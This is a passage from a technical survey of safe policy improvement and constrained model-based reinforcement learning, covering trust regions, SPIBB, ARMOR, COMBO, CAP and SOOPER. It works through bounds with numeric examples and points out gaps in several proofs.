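
But the agent's data come from the states that the old policy visits. Suppose the cart could take a shortcut down a ramp that the old policy never uses. Taking the shortcut would raise the return by 1 if the old policy then steered the cart down the ramp. The new policy takes the shortcut but steers badly on the ramp, which lowers the return by 20. The new policy looks better by 1 when judged only at the old policy's states, but its real return is 19 lower.

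In Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration, the agent follows the new policy with probability α at every step and the old one otherwise. The cart then takes the shortcut with probability α, and both takes it and steers badly with probability α², so the expected return changes by α − 20α². This is positive for any α between 0 and 0.05 and highest at α = 0.025, where the gain is 0.0125. Because the benefit grows with α and the harm with α², a small enough α improves the return whenever the new policy's average advantage at the old policy's states is positive.

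In general, let A be that average advantage, and let ε be the largest size that the new policy's average advantage reaches in any single state. The return then rises by at least

α/(1 − γ) × (A − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α))).

Kakade and Langford multiply values by 1 − γ, so they lie between 0 and the largest reward R. On that scale, a step of α = (1 − γ)A/(4R) guarantees a gain of at least A²/(8R). With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and A = 0.1, α is 0.0025. The cart then follows the new policy about once in 400 steps, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

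The full algorithm repeatedly gets a promising new policy from a learner, estimates A from real runs, and stops when the estimate is too small. With a tolerance of 0.05 and R = 1, it stops after at most 28,800 rounds. If there are two actions and the whole procedure must succeed with 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.6 million real runs per round.

The theorem covers random dynamics, but the agent must be able to restart from a chosen distribution of states, and improvement is guaranteed only for runs that begin from that distribution. Restarting from a wide range of states helps the agent find improvements in states it would otherwise rarely reach. Meanwhile, the return from the ordinary starting states may fall. Kakade and Langford say that, in general, an update cannot improve the return from both distributions.

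### Trust regions

A mixture is awkward to use, because after many updates it contains every earlier policy. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) extends the bound to any two stochastic policies by replacing α with a distance between them. *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies* (2023) writes the result as

new return ≥ old return + A/(1 − γ) − 2εγ/(1 − γ)² × (largest KL divergence between the policies at any state),

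where ε is now the largest size of any single advantage. *Safe Policy Iteration* gives the intuition: similar policies visit similar states, so value estimates made for the old policy remain good estimates for the new one.

The bound can certify only very small updates. If x is the largest total variation distance between the policies at any state, then A/(1 − γ) is at most 2εx/(1 − γ), and the penalty is at least 4εγx²/(1 − γ)². The bound can therefore guarantee an improvement only if x is below (1 − γ)/(2γ), which is about 0.5% for γ = 0.99.

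The practical algorithm takes larger steps because it drops the penalty and limits the average divergence instead of the largest one. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) prove versions of the bound that use averages, so a step with an average KL divergence of at most δ also has a worst-case loss of √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is again the largest average advantage in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, that is 1,400 times ε. *Constrained Policy Optimization* reports that such steps usually improve the policy, which is much better than the bound guarantees. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) still starts from the bound to train language models, but replaces the maximum over prompts with an average over a batch.

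### When a learned model supplies the advantages

Neither result accounts for errors in the advantages, and smaller steps do not correct them. If a learned model estimates A as 0.1 when it is really −0.02, then with α = 0.0025 and γ = 0.9, the update lowers the return by about 0.0005 on Kakade and Langford's scale. A smaller α reduces the loss but never turns it into a gain. A trust region has the same weakness, because the predicted gain and its error shrink together as the policies get closer.

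The model's error has to be smaller than the advantage the agent hopes to exploit. This gets harder as the policy improves, because the remaining advantages approach zero while the error may not shrink. Kakade and Langford call the point at which the best available advantage falls below the learner's error the "breaking point", after which they can no longer guarantee improvement.

*Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) points out that function approximation can corrupt updates even when the agent has a model of the environment or unlimited data, and that no version of conservative policy iteration with function approximation keeps the guarantee at every step. *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* (2016) controls the error by simulating enough runs from the current state. But in a learned model, extra runs remove only the random part of the error, and the error from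 the model's inaccuracies remains.

### Comparing two policies inside the same model

An agent with several plausible models can compare a baseline policy with a replacement within each model. Here are the returns of the baseline and two possible replacements.

| | Baseline | Candidate | Steady policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 42 | 55 |
| Model B | 50 | 53 | 55 |
| Model C | 60 | 61 | 55 |
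| Worst return | 40 | 42 | 55 |
| Worst difference from baseline | 0 | +1 | −5 |

A rule that compares a policy's worst return with the baseline's average return rejects the candidate, because 42 is less than 50. But the candidate beats the baseline by at least 1 in every model, so it is certain to be an improvement if one of the three models is true. The same rule accepts the steady policy, and planning against the worst model would also choose it, although it returns 5 less than the baseline if model C is true.

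Separate bounds are too loose here because they count the shared uncertainty twice. If the models differ mainly in friction, and friction slows both policies alike, most of the uncertainty cancels in the difference. It doesn't cancel when the policies visit different states. In the earlier example, the hard push beat the gentle one under two of the three ensemble members and was more than 23 worse under the third.

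Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow turned this comparison into an objective in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016). The agent looks for the policy π with the highest value of

the lowest, over all plausible models, of (return of π − return of the baseline).

The baseline scores zero because its return equals its own in every model. The best policy therefore scores at least zero, and if the true environment is in the set of models, that policy's real return is at least the baseline's. The argument holds for random environments and doesn't require the data to cover either policy.

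Petrik and colleagues proved that this optimisation is NP-hard and proposed an approximate algorithm. Ordinary worst-case planning is easy for sa-rectangular sets because the worst outcome at each state-action pair is the one with the lowest value. In this problem, though, an outcome that lowers the candidate's return may lower the baseline's even more. The worst choice at one pair therefore depends on how often both policies reach it, which depends on the choices at other pairs.

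Testing a single candidate on an ensemble is much easier. With five members, it requires computing ten returns, two per member. But the result is a guarantee only if at least one member doesn't overestimate the candidate's gain over the baseline.

### ARMOR

*Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses the same objective with a learned set of models. Its algorithm, ARMOR, builds the set much as Uehara and Sun do, keeping every model whose fit to the recorded transitions and rewards is within α of the best. If the model class is finite and contains the true model, the new policy is at least as good as the baseline with probability 1 − δ, as long as α exceeds a constant times ln(M/δ), where M is the number of models in the class.

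Any larger α is also safe. Raising α adds models to the set, so the agent may have to give up improvements that fail in one of them, but it can always keep the baseline policy. If α is too small, the set can exclude the true model, and the guarantee no longer applies.

The baseline can differ from the policy that collected the data. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example with five cells in a row, with the agent starting in the middle. The leftmost cell gives a reward of 0.1 and the rightmost gives 1, but all the data come from a policy that only goes left. A typical offline method also goes left. Now suppose the baseline goes right. Some models that fit the data have a large reward on the right, so in those models going left is much worse than the baseline. The agent therefore copies the baseline and gets the reward of 1, although it has no data about that side.

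The same reasoning would make ARMOR copy a bad baseline. If the baseline drives the cart off a dock that does not appear in the data, some plausible model assigns a high reward there, and an agent that must never do worse than the baseline in any plausible model has to follow it. ARMOR has a second theorem that bounds how far its policy can fall short of any other policy, but that bound grows when the data cover the baseline poorly, so it would offer no protection in the dock example.

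Both theorems cover random dynamics but assume that the agent can consult the baseline in every state and solve the optimisation exactly. The implementation trains one neural network model rather than an ensemble and replaces the strict limit on fit with a weighted penalty, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the trained policies. Bhardwaj and colleagues found in experiments that ARMOR improved on the baseline across a broad range of settings.

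### Keeping the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) proposed a simpler rule in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (SPIBB). The agent counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the data. If a pair's count is below a threshold N, the new policy must give that action the same probability as the baseline does in that state. It can redistribute the remaining probability freely.

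Suppose the baseline at some position pushes gently 50% of the time, moderately 30% and hard 20%, and the data contain only a few hard pushes there. The new policy still pushes hard 20% of the time and gives the other 80% to either gentle or moderate pushes, whichever has the higher value in the model. The rule therefore can't reduce how often the baseline's risky actions are taken until there are enough data about them.

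The theorem applies to finitely many states and actions, with random dynamics. If S is the number of states, K the number of actions and V the largest possible size of a return, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

real gain over the baseline ≥ gain in the model − 4V/(1 − γ) × √(2 ln(2SK × 2ˢ/δ) / N).

Ordinary planning in the fitted model would need at least N visits to every pair for a guarantee like this, but SPIBB needs them only where it departs from the baseline. This works because the baseline collected the data. After a well-recorded action, the cart may roll into a state that the data hardly cover, where the agent follows the baseline. The recorded runs already show what tends to happen next, so the proof can treat everything until the next well-recorded action as one long step.

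N still has to be very large. With ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9, V = 10 and 95% confidence, reducing the margin to 1 takes about 4.4 million visits to each state-action pair where the new policy differs from the baseline. If the model predicts a gain of 2, about 1.1 million visits to each of these pairs are enough to show that the new policy is no worse. Laroche and colleagues used far lower thresholds in their experiments, so their good results are evidence for the rule but not applications of the theorem.

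Later papers relaxed this rule and gave a tighter bound. In 2019, Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes replaced the hard threshold with a budget that lets the policy change a little where data are moderately scarce and more where they are plentiful. In 2022, Scholl and colleagues found problems in the theory behind that version and gave a corrected algorithm with a proof.

*More for Less* (Wienhöft et al., 2023) reduces the amount of data needed. The factor 2ˢ in the earlier bound comes from checking every possible set of next states, as in the counting inequality for random environments. With 100 states and four actions, this factor contributes 69 of the logarithm's total of 79. The paper removes it by splitting each random step into a chain of two-way choices. The required number of visits then grows with the logarithm of the number of states, rather than roughly in proportion to the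 number of states.

### COMBO

Yu, Kumar and colleagues, in *COMBO*, try to do without both visit counts and the error estimates that MOPO and MOReL need. Their algorithm trains a critic on a mixture of recorded and model-generated data. During training it lowers the values of state-action pairs that the policy visits in the model and raises the values of pairs in the data. For a table of values, this amounts to subtracting

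β × (ρ − d) / (fd + (1 − f)ρ)

at every update, where ρ is how often the policy visits the pair in the model, d is how often the pair occurs in the data, and f is the share of recorded data in the mixture. (This assumes that the policy itself generates the model data.) With f = 0.5, a pair with ρ = 0.3 and d = 0.1 has a penalty of β. If the frequencies are the other way round, the pair gets a bonus of β.

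Yu, Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy is at most ζ worse than the behaviour policy. Apart from constants and smaller terms, ζ is

γf/(1 − γ)² × sampling error + γ(1 − f)/(1 − γ)² × model error − βC/(1 − γ).

Limited data causes the sampling error, and f lets the agent rely more on whichever source is better. C is a lower bound on how much the new policy's average penalty exceeds the behaviour policy's. The new policy was chosen despite its larger penalty, so its return before penalties must be higher by at least the difference in penalties. C therefore counts in the new policy's favour.

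The proof requires C to be positive and β to be large. A large β works against a positive C because it pushes the policy back towards the data, and C = 0 when the policy is identical to the behaviour policy. The agent also can't compute ζ without knowing the model error. COMBO can run without an estimate of that error, but the strength of its guarantee is then unknown. The analysis allows random dynamics but covers only tables of values, not neural networks.

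The experimental evidence for COMBO is stronger. On the half-cheetah jumping task from MOPO's experiments, COMBO reached an average return of 5,309, compared with 4,017 for MOPO and 3,229 for MOReL. In another task, a robot arm had to learn to close a door from recordings in which only 5% of runs ended with the door closed. It succeeded 98% of the time with COMBO and 66% with MOPO. Yu, Kumar and colleagues chose their settings using only the offline data, picking the one with the lowest difference between values on model-generated and recorded pairs.

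### When no single model fits everything

ARMOR's proof assumes that one of the models is true. *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Local Misspecification* (Dong, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2022) assumes only that, for each policy of interest, some model is accurate at the states that policy visits.

Their illustration is like a building with ten doors and ten keys. The agent picks a door and then a key, and only the key with the same number opens the door. Every model in the class gives each key the same chance of working at every door. A model fitted equally to all the combinations would give every key a 10% chance, so it would not favor the matching key. But a model in which key 3 always works is exactly right for the policy "door 3, key 3", because that policy never uses the other nine doors, where the model is wrong.

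Dong and colleagues choose the policy and the model together. Their algorithm scores each policy-model pair by taking the policy's return in the model and subtracting two penalties, then picks the pair with the highest score. The first penalty measures how badly the model predicts the value of the recorded next states, weighted by how often the policy would visit each recorded state-action pair. The second is proportional to the share of time the policy spends where the data are too thin. For "door 3, key 4", a model in which key 4 always works predicts success, but the recorded failures at door 3 contradict it, and the first penalty removes the gain.

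The theorem compares the chosen policy with every other policy in the class, including the behaviour policy, and holds for random dynamics. Its margin is small only if some model is very accurate along the comparison policy's path. With γ = 0.9 and rewards up to 1, an average total variation error of 0.001 along that path adds 6 to the margin, out of a largest possible return of 10. Limited data widen the margin further. With a million candidates each for models, policies and value functions, and a policy that may visit state-action pairs up to four times as often as they appear in the data, it takes about 29 million transitions to bring that part of the margin down to 1. The algorithm also needs an estimate of how often each pair appears in the data, and errors in this estimate add to the margin.

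### Improvement while still exploring

An online agent also has to explore, and a rule that never allows a decline can leave it stuck with a mediocre policy. Zhang's *Conservative Dual Policy Optimization for Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* aims for both steady improvement and eventual optimality. Posterior sampling, a well-known alternative, draws one plausible model at random in each round and plans as if it were true. This explores well, but the sampled model can change completely between rounds, and the policy changes with it.

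Zhang's algorithm updates the policy in two stages. It first finds the best policy for a single stable model, the one with the smallest squared error on the data. It then adjusts that policy to raise its average return over many plausible models, while keeping the average total variation distance between the original and adjusted policies below a limit η.

The improvement theorem says that the real return changes by at least

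Δ − (model error term) − 2ηι/(1 − γ),

where Δ is the gain in the stable model from re-optimising the policy in this round, and ι is the largest advantage. Δ is never negative, but the update is certain to help only if Δ exceeds the other two terms. Near the end of learning Δ approaches zero, so the theorem permits small declines there unless the model error and η vanish as well. The model error term is large in any case. With a million candidate models, γ = 0.99, states of size at most 1 and runs of 1,000 steps, it is at least 73, and no return can exceed 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The proof further assumes that successive policies visit similar states.

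The other theorem bounds regret, the total shortfall from the optimal policy over all rounds. If posterior sampling has an expected regret of at most D, Zhang's algorithm has at most 3D. For some classes of models, D grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall goes to zero. However, the bound depends on the eluder dimension, a measure of how many times models that fit the data so far can still be wrong about the next observation. Zhang cites a result that even for one-layer neural networks, this dimension grows exponentially with the number of state and action variables, which makes the bound vacuous. Low regret also wouldn't guarantee that a particular update doesn't make the policy worse, because it allows a few very bad rounds.

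The theorems cover random dynamics only when the randomness is well-behaved noise added to the next state. In the experiments, Zhang used neural network ensembles as the plausible models. On half-cheetah, the algorithm learned faster than posterior sampling and reached a higher return, and it performed worse without the limit η.

### Testing before deployment

All of these guarantees depend in some way on the model being nearly right. An agent can avoid this dependence by using the model only to generate a candidate policy and using real data to decide whether to accept it. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) trains a candidate on imagined runs from an ensemble of Gaussian networks, then tests it on real runs of the current policy that were held back from training. A bad model produces candidates that fail the test, so it wastes time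 but shouldn't cause harm.

The test uses importance sampling. For each recorded run, multiply together the ratios

(candidate's probability of the recorded action) / (current policy's probability of it)

over all the steps, and multiply the run's total cost by the result. The average over many runs is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's expected cost. The probability of each transition appears in the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the method works in random environments without any model of them. Berducci and Grosu compute an upper confidence limit on this average with Student's t-test, and deploy the candidate only if the limit is below the allowed cost for every safety requirement. Their theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no expected cost goes up. It says nothing about the reward, which may fall.

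Long runs make this test very demanding. Suppose the current policy pushes left or right with equal probability, and the candidate pushes right 60% of the time. The average squared ratio is 1.04 per step, which compounds to about 1.5 over ten steps and about 2,550 over 200 steps. At 200 steps, one run of the candidate would be worth roughly 2,550 runs of the current policy, even though the two policies differ only slightly.

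The t-test also assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is a poor assumption for rare accidents. If the current policy never sent the cart off the dock in the recorded runs, every recorded cost is zero. The estimate, its standard deviation and the upper limit are then also zero, whatever the candidate does, so the test would approve a candidate that drives off the dock every time. An action that the current policy never takes causes the same problem even with unlimited data, because no recorded run shows its cost. A limit based on the number of failure-free runs would at least not fall to zero.

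The algorithm may also test several candidates on the same held-back data until one passes. The proof divides δ among the safety requirements but not among these attempts. If 20 unsafe candidates each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass about 64% of the time. Tests on shared data are not independent, so the actual probability may be lower. A sound guarantee would still need fresh data or a stricter significance level for each attempt.

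Berducci and Grosu tried the safe updates on a simulated cart that balances a pole for 200 steps, but reported results only for the model-free version. With a well-chosen learning rate, this version learned more slowly than an ordinary policy gradient method. With a rate ten times higher, its costs kept falling, while the ordinary method's costs swung sharply from update to update. When a batch of data was too small to justify a change, the algorithm kept its old policy.

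## Can ensembles keep an agent within safety limits while it learns?

Berducci and Grosu's test stops an update from raising costs, but a constrained Markov decision process sets an absolute limit, or budget, on expected cumulative cost. While it is learning, an agent has to stay within that budget using a model that is still wrong in places.

### A budget for every episode

Suppose the cart's fast route has a return of 10 and a cost of 20, its slow route has a return of 4 and no cost, and the budget is 10. The best policy picks one of the two routes with equal probability at the start of each run, for an average return of 7 and an average cost of 10. Ordinary dynamic programming can't find this policy because it picks a single best action in each state. Linear programming can find it by solving for how often the policy visits each state-action pair, subject to the constraints that the visits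 obey the dynamics and the average cost fits the budget.

A stricter safety requirement is that every policy the agent runs during training stays within the budget, not just the final one. Low reward during training only wastes time, but unsafe behavior can permanently damage a robot. In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) trained a model-free algorithm called FOCOPS on a half-cheetah with a speed limit. It finished at 160, close to the limit of 152, but had broken the limit in about 203 of 1,000 episodes by then.

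### Raising the predicted cost

The algorithm of Ma and colleagues, CAP (conservative and adaptive penalty), applies MOPO's idea to cost. It plans with the inflated cost

c(s, a) + γB × u(s, a),

where B is the largest possible total of future costs, and u is at least the total variation distance between the learned and true distributions over next states. By the telescoping lemma, a policy's real cost is at most its inflated cost in the model. Any policy whose inflated cost fits the budget is therefore safe in the real environment, even if that environment is random.

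With finitely many states and actions, the agent can compute u from visit counts. If there are S states and K actions, and the data contain n visits to a pair, the feasibility theorem uses

u = √(S/(8n) × ln(4SK/δ))

and holds with probability at least 1 − δ. To cover every policy in N episodes of training, Ma and colleagues replace δ with δ/N. This costs little because N appears only inside the logarithm. In their test gridworld, which has 64 states and four actions, covering 30 episodes instead of one raises u by 16% at 95% confidence.

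In the gridworld, u itself is too large for the test to be practical. With γ = 0.99 and costs of 0 or 1, γB is 99, while the limit is 0.1 (apparently an average per step). Even a policy with no real cost passes only if its average u is below about 0.001, which requires about 104 million visits to each pair on its path, but the experiment collected only 15,000 transitions in all. At the start there are no visits, so no policy passes and the agent has no certified way to collect its first data. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the inflated problem may have no solution.

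### What an adaptive weight gives up

In practice, CAP replaces γBu with κ/√n and adjusts the weight κ after each episode:

new κ = old κ + α × (observed cost − budget).

Suppose the budget is 10, α = 0.1 and κ starts at 1. A cost of 7 lowers κ to 0.7, and a cost of 9 lowers it to 0.6. If the next episode costs 14, κ rises back to 1, but the violation has already happened. The rule keeps lowering the penalty weight κ while the agent is under budget, so it finds the right weight partly by going too low. The feasibility theorem no longer applies, because it requires a penalty that is always large enough.

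On the gridworld, CAP still reached nearly the best possible return, and Ma and colleagues report no violations in 100 trials. They also report that CAP's first policy had a higher average return than the best safe policy, possibly because it broke the limit. That possibility is hard to reconcile with zero violations unless the count excludes the first policy.

For continuous states, CAP samples sequences of actions, simulates them in an ensemble, and refines the best ones that fit the inflated budget. If too few fit, it refines the sequences with the lowest predicted cost, so the agent still acts. The table gives the half-cheetah results after 100 episodes.

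| Weight κ | Return | Cost (limit 152) | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 |

The adaptive weight gave the best return among the versions that ended within the limit, but a fixed weight of 1 (κ = 1) was safer during training. The difference was larger on a racing task with camera images, where the car was never supposed to skid. The adaptive version skidded in 93 of 200 episodes, while the fixed version skidded in 30 but barely learned to drive.

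The half-cheetah version also uses MOPO's penalty, so it penalizes noise and may miss disagreement between models. The camera version uses the disagreement between five models that each predict one step ahead.

### Limiting the disagreement itself

Zanger and colleagues restrict the data that the policy learns from instead of changing the predicted cost. They measure disagreement as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the members' Gaussian predictions. If two members predict the same standard deviation, the divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance. Means 0.1 metres apart have a divergence of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 0.1 metres, but 0.02 if it is 0.5 metres. The measure therefore doesn't depend on units, and a given difference between predictions counts for less where the environment is noisier.

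When the average disagreement in the imagined data exceeds the limit, the algorithm mixes in enough real data to bring the average over the mixture down to the limit. If the disagreement is 0.5 and the limit is 0.2, at least 60% of the data must be real. The algorithm also shortens the imagined runs.

Mixing reduces the influence of the model's errors but doesn't correct them. The limit applies to an average, so it can be met even when a few predictions are very uncertain. Some of the real data also come from older policies and so don't fully match the current one. Zanger and colleagues reduce this mismatch by starting imagined runs more often from states that similar policies visited.

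Zanger and colleagues' bound on the change in return also applies to cost, so a new policy is safe if the old policy's cost, plus the predicted change, plus an error term, is within the budget. Suppose γ = 0.99, the policy and the model each have an error of 1%, and the cost of any one step differs from its predicted value by at most 1. The error term is then about 12, which alone would exceed a budget of 10. The practical algorithm drops this term. In simulated runs, it also uses the mean prediction as the next state instead of sampling from the predicted distribution, so it can underestimate the cost of a policy that is safe on average but sometimes enters an unsafe state. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than model-free methods, with about the same level of constraint satisfaction. The gain is mainly in data, though fewer real steps also mean fewer chances to do damage.

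### Safety under every member

A barrier certificate replaces the average cost with a region the agent must never leave. In *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), Luo and Ma train a function that is non-negative inside the region and negative outside it. The region must contain the starting states and exclude every unsafe state. The policy's next action from any state in the region must keep the agent inside it under every model in the ensemble.

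The region must exclude states where an accident has not happened yet but can no longer be avoided. For example, a cart rolling fast towards the edge has not fallen when it is ten centimetres away, but no action can stop it in time. In the earlier table of three members' predictions, this method would reject the hard push because member C predicts a fall, whatever A and B predict.

The certificate is valid only if the ensemble members' predictions cover the true next state. Luo and Ma use adversarial search to look for states that violate the certificate's conditions, but the search can miss some. Their agent started from a safe policy that earned little reward and had no safety violations while training on simple tasks with two to four state variables, where earlier methods had hundreds. The theory assumes deterministic dynamics. With Gaussian noise, the agent can leave any bounded safe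 region, and a 0.1% chance of leaving per step becomes a 63% chance over 1,000 steps.

### Calibrated models

Both the barrier certificate and the next method depend on a calibrated model. Such a model gives a mean prediction μ and an uncertainty e for each state variable, and with high probability the true average next state lies within βe of μ at every state and action. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) used calibrated models for exploration.

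For the three members in the cart example, β = 2 gives a band of 2.84 to 3.16 metres after a gentle push and −2.44 to 3.44 metres after a hard one. An optimistic agent would try the hard push because it plans with the best outcome in the band, while a pessimistic agent would not because it plans with the worst. An agent that explores safely can use the same band optimistically for reward and pessimistically for cost.

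### Handing over to a safe policy

SOOPER, Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, works this way. It needs a prior policy that is safe but may collect little reward, perhaps one trained in a simulator or from old data. The prior policy resembles Cohen and Hutter's mentor, except that the agent can run it without asking anyone.

Before each action, the agent adds the discounted cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost, and it switches to the prior policy if the total reaches the budget. It computes the estimate by simulating the proposed action followed by the prior policy, using the mean predictions μ and noise, and adding λ|e| to the cost at every step, where |e| is the length of the uncertainty vector.

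Suppose the budget is 10 and the discounted cost so far is 4. The pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost must also be discounted back to the start of the episode. If that discounted estimate is 5.6, the total is 9.6 and the agent continues. If it is 6.4, the total is 10.4 and the prior policy takes over. At step 50 with γ = 0.99, the discount is 0.605, so the two estimates correspond to future costs of about 9.3 and 10.6 measured from that step.

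The test checks only whether the prior policy could still take over after one more action, not whether the new policy is safe in the long run. The agent can therefore visit states that the prior policy would avoid, as long as the prior policy can get out of them without exceeding the safety limit.

Wendl and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The proof assumes that after a handover the prior policy stays in control until the episode ends. In a deterministic environment with a calibrated model, the guarantee holds because the agent checked, before the new policy's last action, that the prior policy could take over afterwards without exceeding the budget.

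### A gap when outcomes are random

In a random environment, the proof appears to have a gap. The test shows that handing over at the next step would keep the expected cost, averaged over the noise, within the budget. But the agent hands over mainly in runs where the noise was unfavorable, and in runs where it was favorable, the agent goes on to take new risks with almost the whole budget left.

Suppose the model is exact, the prior policy has zero cost, and a fallen cart incurs a cost of 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 100 with γ = 0.99. The new policy earns more reward by stopping 1.4 standard deviations of wheel slip from the edge, with an 8% chance of a fall each time. The expected cost of one such stop is 0.08 × 0.99 × 100 = 7.92, so it passes the test with a budget of 10. If the cart doesn't fall, the cost so far is still zero, so the next stop passes too. After ten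 stops, the cart has fallen in 57% of runs and the expected discounted cost is about 54, more than five times the budget.

The proof considers runs with and without a handover separately. For the runs with a handover, it uses an inequality that holds only on average over both kinds of run. The smoothness assumptions do not rule out the example, since a steep but continuous edge would have the same effect.

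An agent could avoid the problem by deducting from its budget each action's expected extra cost, compared with handing over to the prior policy immediately, whether or not an accident follows. The first stop would use up 7.92 of the budget, leaving too little for a second. By Kakade and Langford's formula, the agent's expected total cost equals the prior policy's expected cost plus the expected sum of these deductions. With a learned model, each deduction would also have to allow for the model's error.

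### The size of the penalty

The theorem sets the penalty weight at

λ = c × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √d) × β/σ,

where c is the largest cost per step, d is the number of state variables and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. (If the model's kernel, described below, has a bound larger than c, that bound replaces c.) With γ = 0.99, d = 4, β = 2, σ = 0.1 and c = 1, the weight is 99 × 3 × 2/0.1 = 5,940.

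An uncertainty of 0.001 at every step then adds 5.94 per step to the pessimistic cost estimate, or 594 over a run, although no run can cost more than 100. Even if the prior policy incurs no cost, the estimate stays within a budget of 10 only when the average uncertainty is below about 0.000017. To reach that level, an agent that had to estimate each average next state separately would need about 141 million observations of every state-action pair that the prior policy uses.

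The weight grows as the noise shrinks because the proof compares two Gaussian distributions over next states, one centred at the model's prediction and the other at the true average. If the centres are 0.01 apart and σ = 0.1, the distributions overlap almost completely, with a total variation distance of about 0.04. With σ = 0.01 the distance is 0.38, and with σ = 0.001 it is almost 1. When the distributions barely overlap, the bound has to cover a completely different future, even if the two next states are only 0.01 apart.

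The method can still work in quiet environments because less noise also makes each observation more precise. After n visits to one pair, e is roughly σ/√n, so σ cancels in the product λ|e|. The larger weight mainly affects unfamiliar states, where e depends on the model's initial uncertainty instead of on noisy data.

### Learning inside the budget

SOOPER trains its new policy in the model without a cost constraint. An imagined run ends whenever the test would trigger a handover, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the prior policy's remaining return. The new policy so learns to avoid handovers when it can get a higher return by itself. When Wendl and colleagues removed these endings in experiments on a cart-pole and a race car, costs stayed high because the policy never learned which actions caused handovers.

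The planning objective also adds a bonus proportional to |e|. Visiting uncertain states improves the model, which lowers the pessimistic cost estimates and lets more policies pass the test. According to Wendl and colleagues, *ActSafe* (As and colleagues, 2025) instead first explores safely without regard to reward, and its guarantee of good performance covers only the final policy. If the best return is 10 per episode, an agent could get zero return for 100 episodes, a regret of 1,000, and still satisfy such a guarantee if its final policy performs well.

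SOOPER's second theorem bounds the regret over N episodes by a constant times Γ^(7/2) × √N, where Γ measures how much roughly N log N observations can reveal about the dynamics. The bound on average regret per episode goes to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N. For a common class of very smooth functions with four state and two action variables, a standard bound has Γ growing like the seventh power of log N. This is slow enough for the bound on average regret to approach zero eventually, but it starts to fall only after about 10²¹ episodes.

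The optimal policy must also leave some of the budget unused, and the prior policy must incur no more safety cost than the optimal one from any state. If it doesn't, SOOPER can converge only to the best policy among those that always let the prior policy take over without exceeding the budget.

*Safe guaranteed exploration for non-linear systems* (Prajapat and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method from control engineering. As Wendl and colleagues describe it, the method plans a short way ahead at every step and ensures that the system can always return to a safe state. Such methods keep the system safe while learning its dynamics, but they are hard to compute when there are many state variables.

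### Assumptions an ensemble cannot supply

Wendl and colleagues' theorems assume Gaussian noise that doesn't depend on the state, dynamics with a known bound on their complexity, known Lipschitz constants, and a prior policy that is safe under every initially plausible model. The complexity bound suits a Gaussian process, a model that predicts a function at a new point from its values at similar points. A kernel defines which points count as similar, and a function that varies more smoothly by that measure has a smaller kernel norm. Given an upper limit on this norm, a formula gives a β that makes the band calibrated everywhere.

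SOOPER's experiments use neural network ensembles and set e to the standard deviation of the members' predictions. No comparable formula exists for ensembles. A designer can rescale the band until it contains the right share of held-out data, but this checks only the band's average coverage over familiar states. Where all the members make the same wrong prediction, e is zero, so no finite β can widen the band enough to contain the true value.

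Switching back to a Gaussian process would still leave a problem, because no one can determine the kernel norm of a real robot's dynamics from a finite dataset. If the assumed limit on that norm is too low, the band is too narrow. The smoothness assumption is also doubtful. The navigation benchmark assigns a cost of 1 as soon as the robot enters a hazard zone, so its cost function is not Lipschitz. The formula for λ doesn't include the Lipschitz constants, which makes this less of a problem. However, the regret bound does include the reward and dynamics constants, and the reward jumps in the same way at the goal.

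The assumption of Gaussian noise is easier to test, and safety does not seem to depend on it much. Wendl and colleagues added uniform disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions between −1 and 1, and SOOPER still met its constraints on all the tasks. The safety of the prior policy matters more. They trained most of their prior policies in randomised simulators, with an extra cost wherever the simulators disagreed.

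### Simulated robots and a real car

On five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues changed the physics after training the prior policy, such as the length of a pole or the strength of a motor. Each method then continued learning under the new physics, with five random seeds per task. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout on every task, and no other method that did so clearly outperformed it. It also worked on a cart-pole task with only camera images, and on a navigation task whose prior policy came from 2 million recorded transitions.

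Another test halved the goal's radius from 0.3 to 0.15, which made the goal harder to find. Agents that had to learn their new policy from scratch failed within 200 episodes, even with the prior policy as a fallback. Starting from the prior policy's behaviour worked, so the prior policy was useful for guiding exploration as well as for safety.

Wendl and colleagues chose the penalty weight in these experiments instead of using the value from the theorem. On the cart-pole task, higher weights made the agent meet the constraint more reliably, while lower weights gave better performance.

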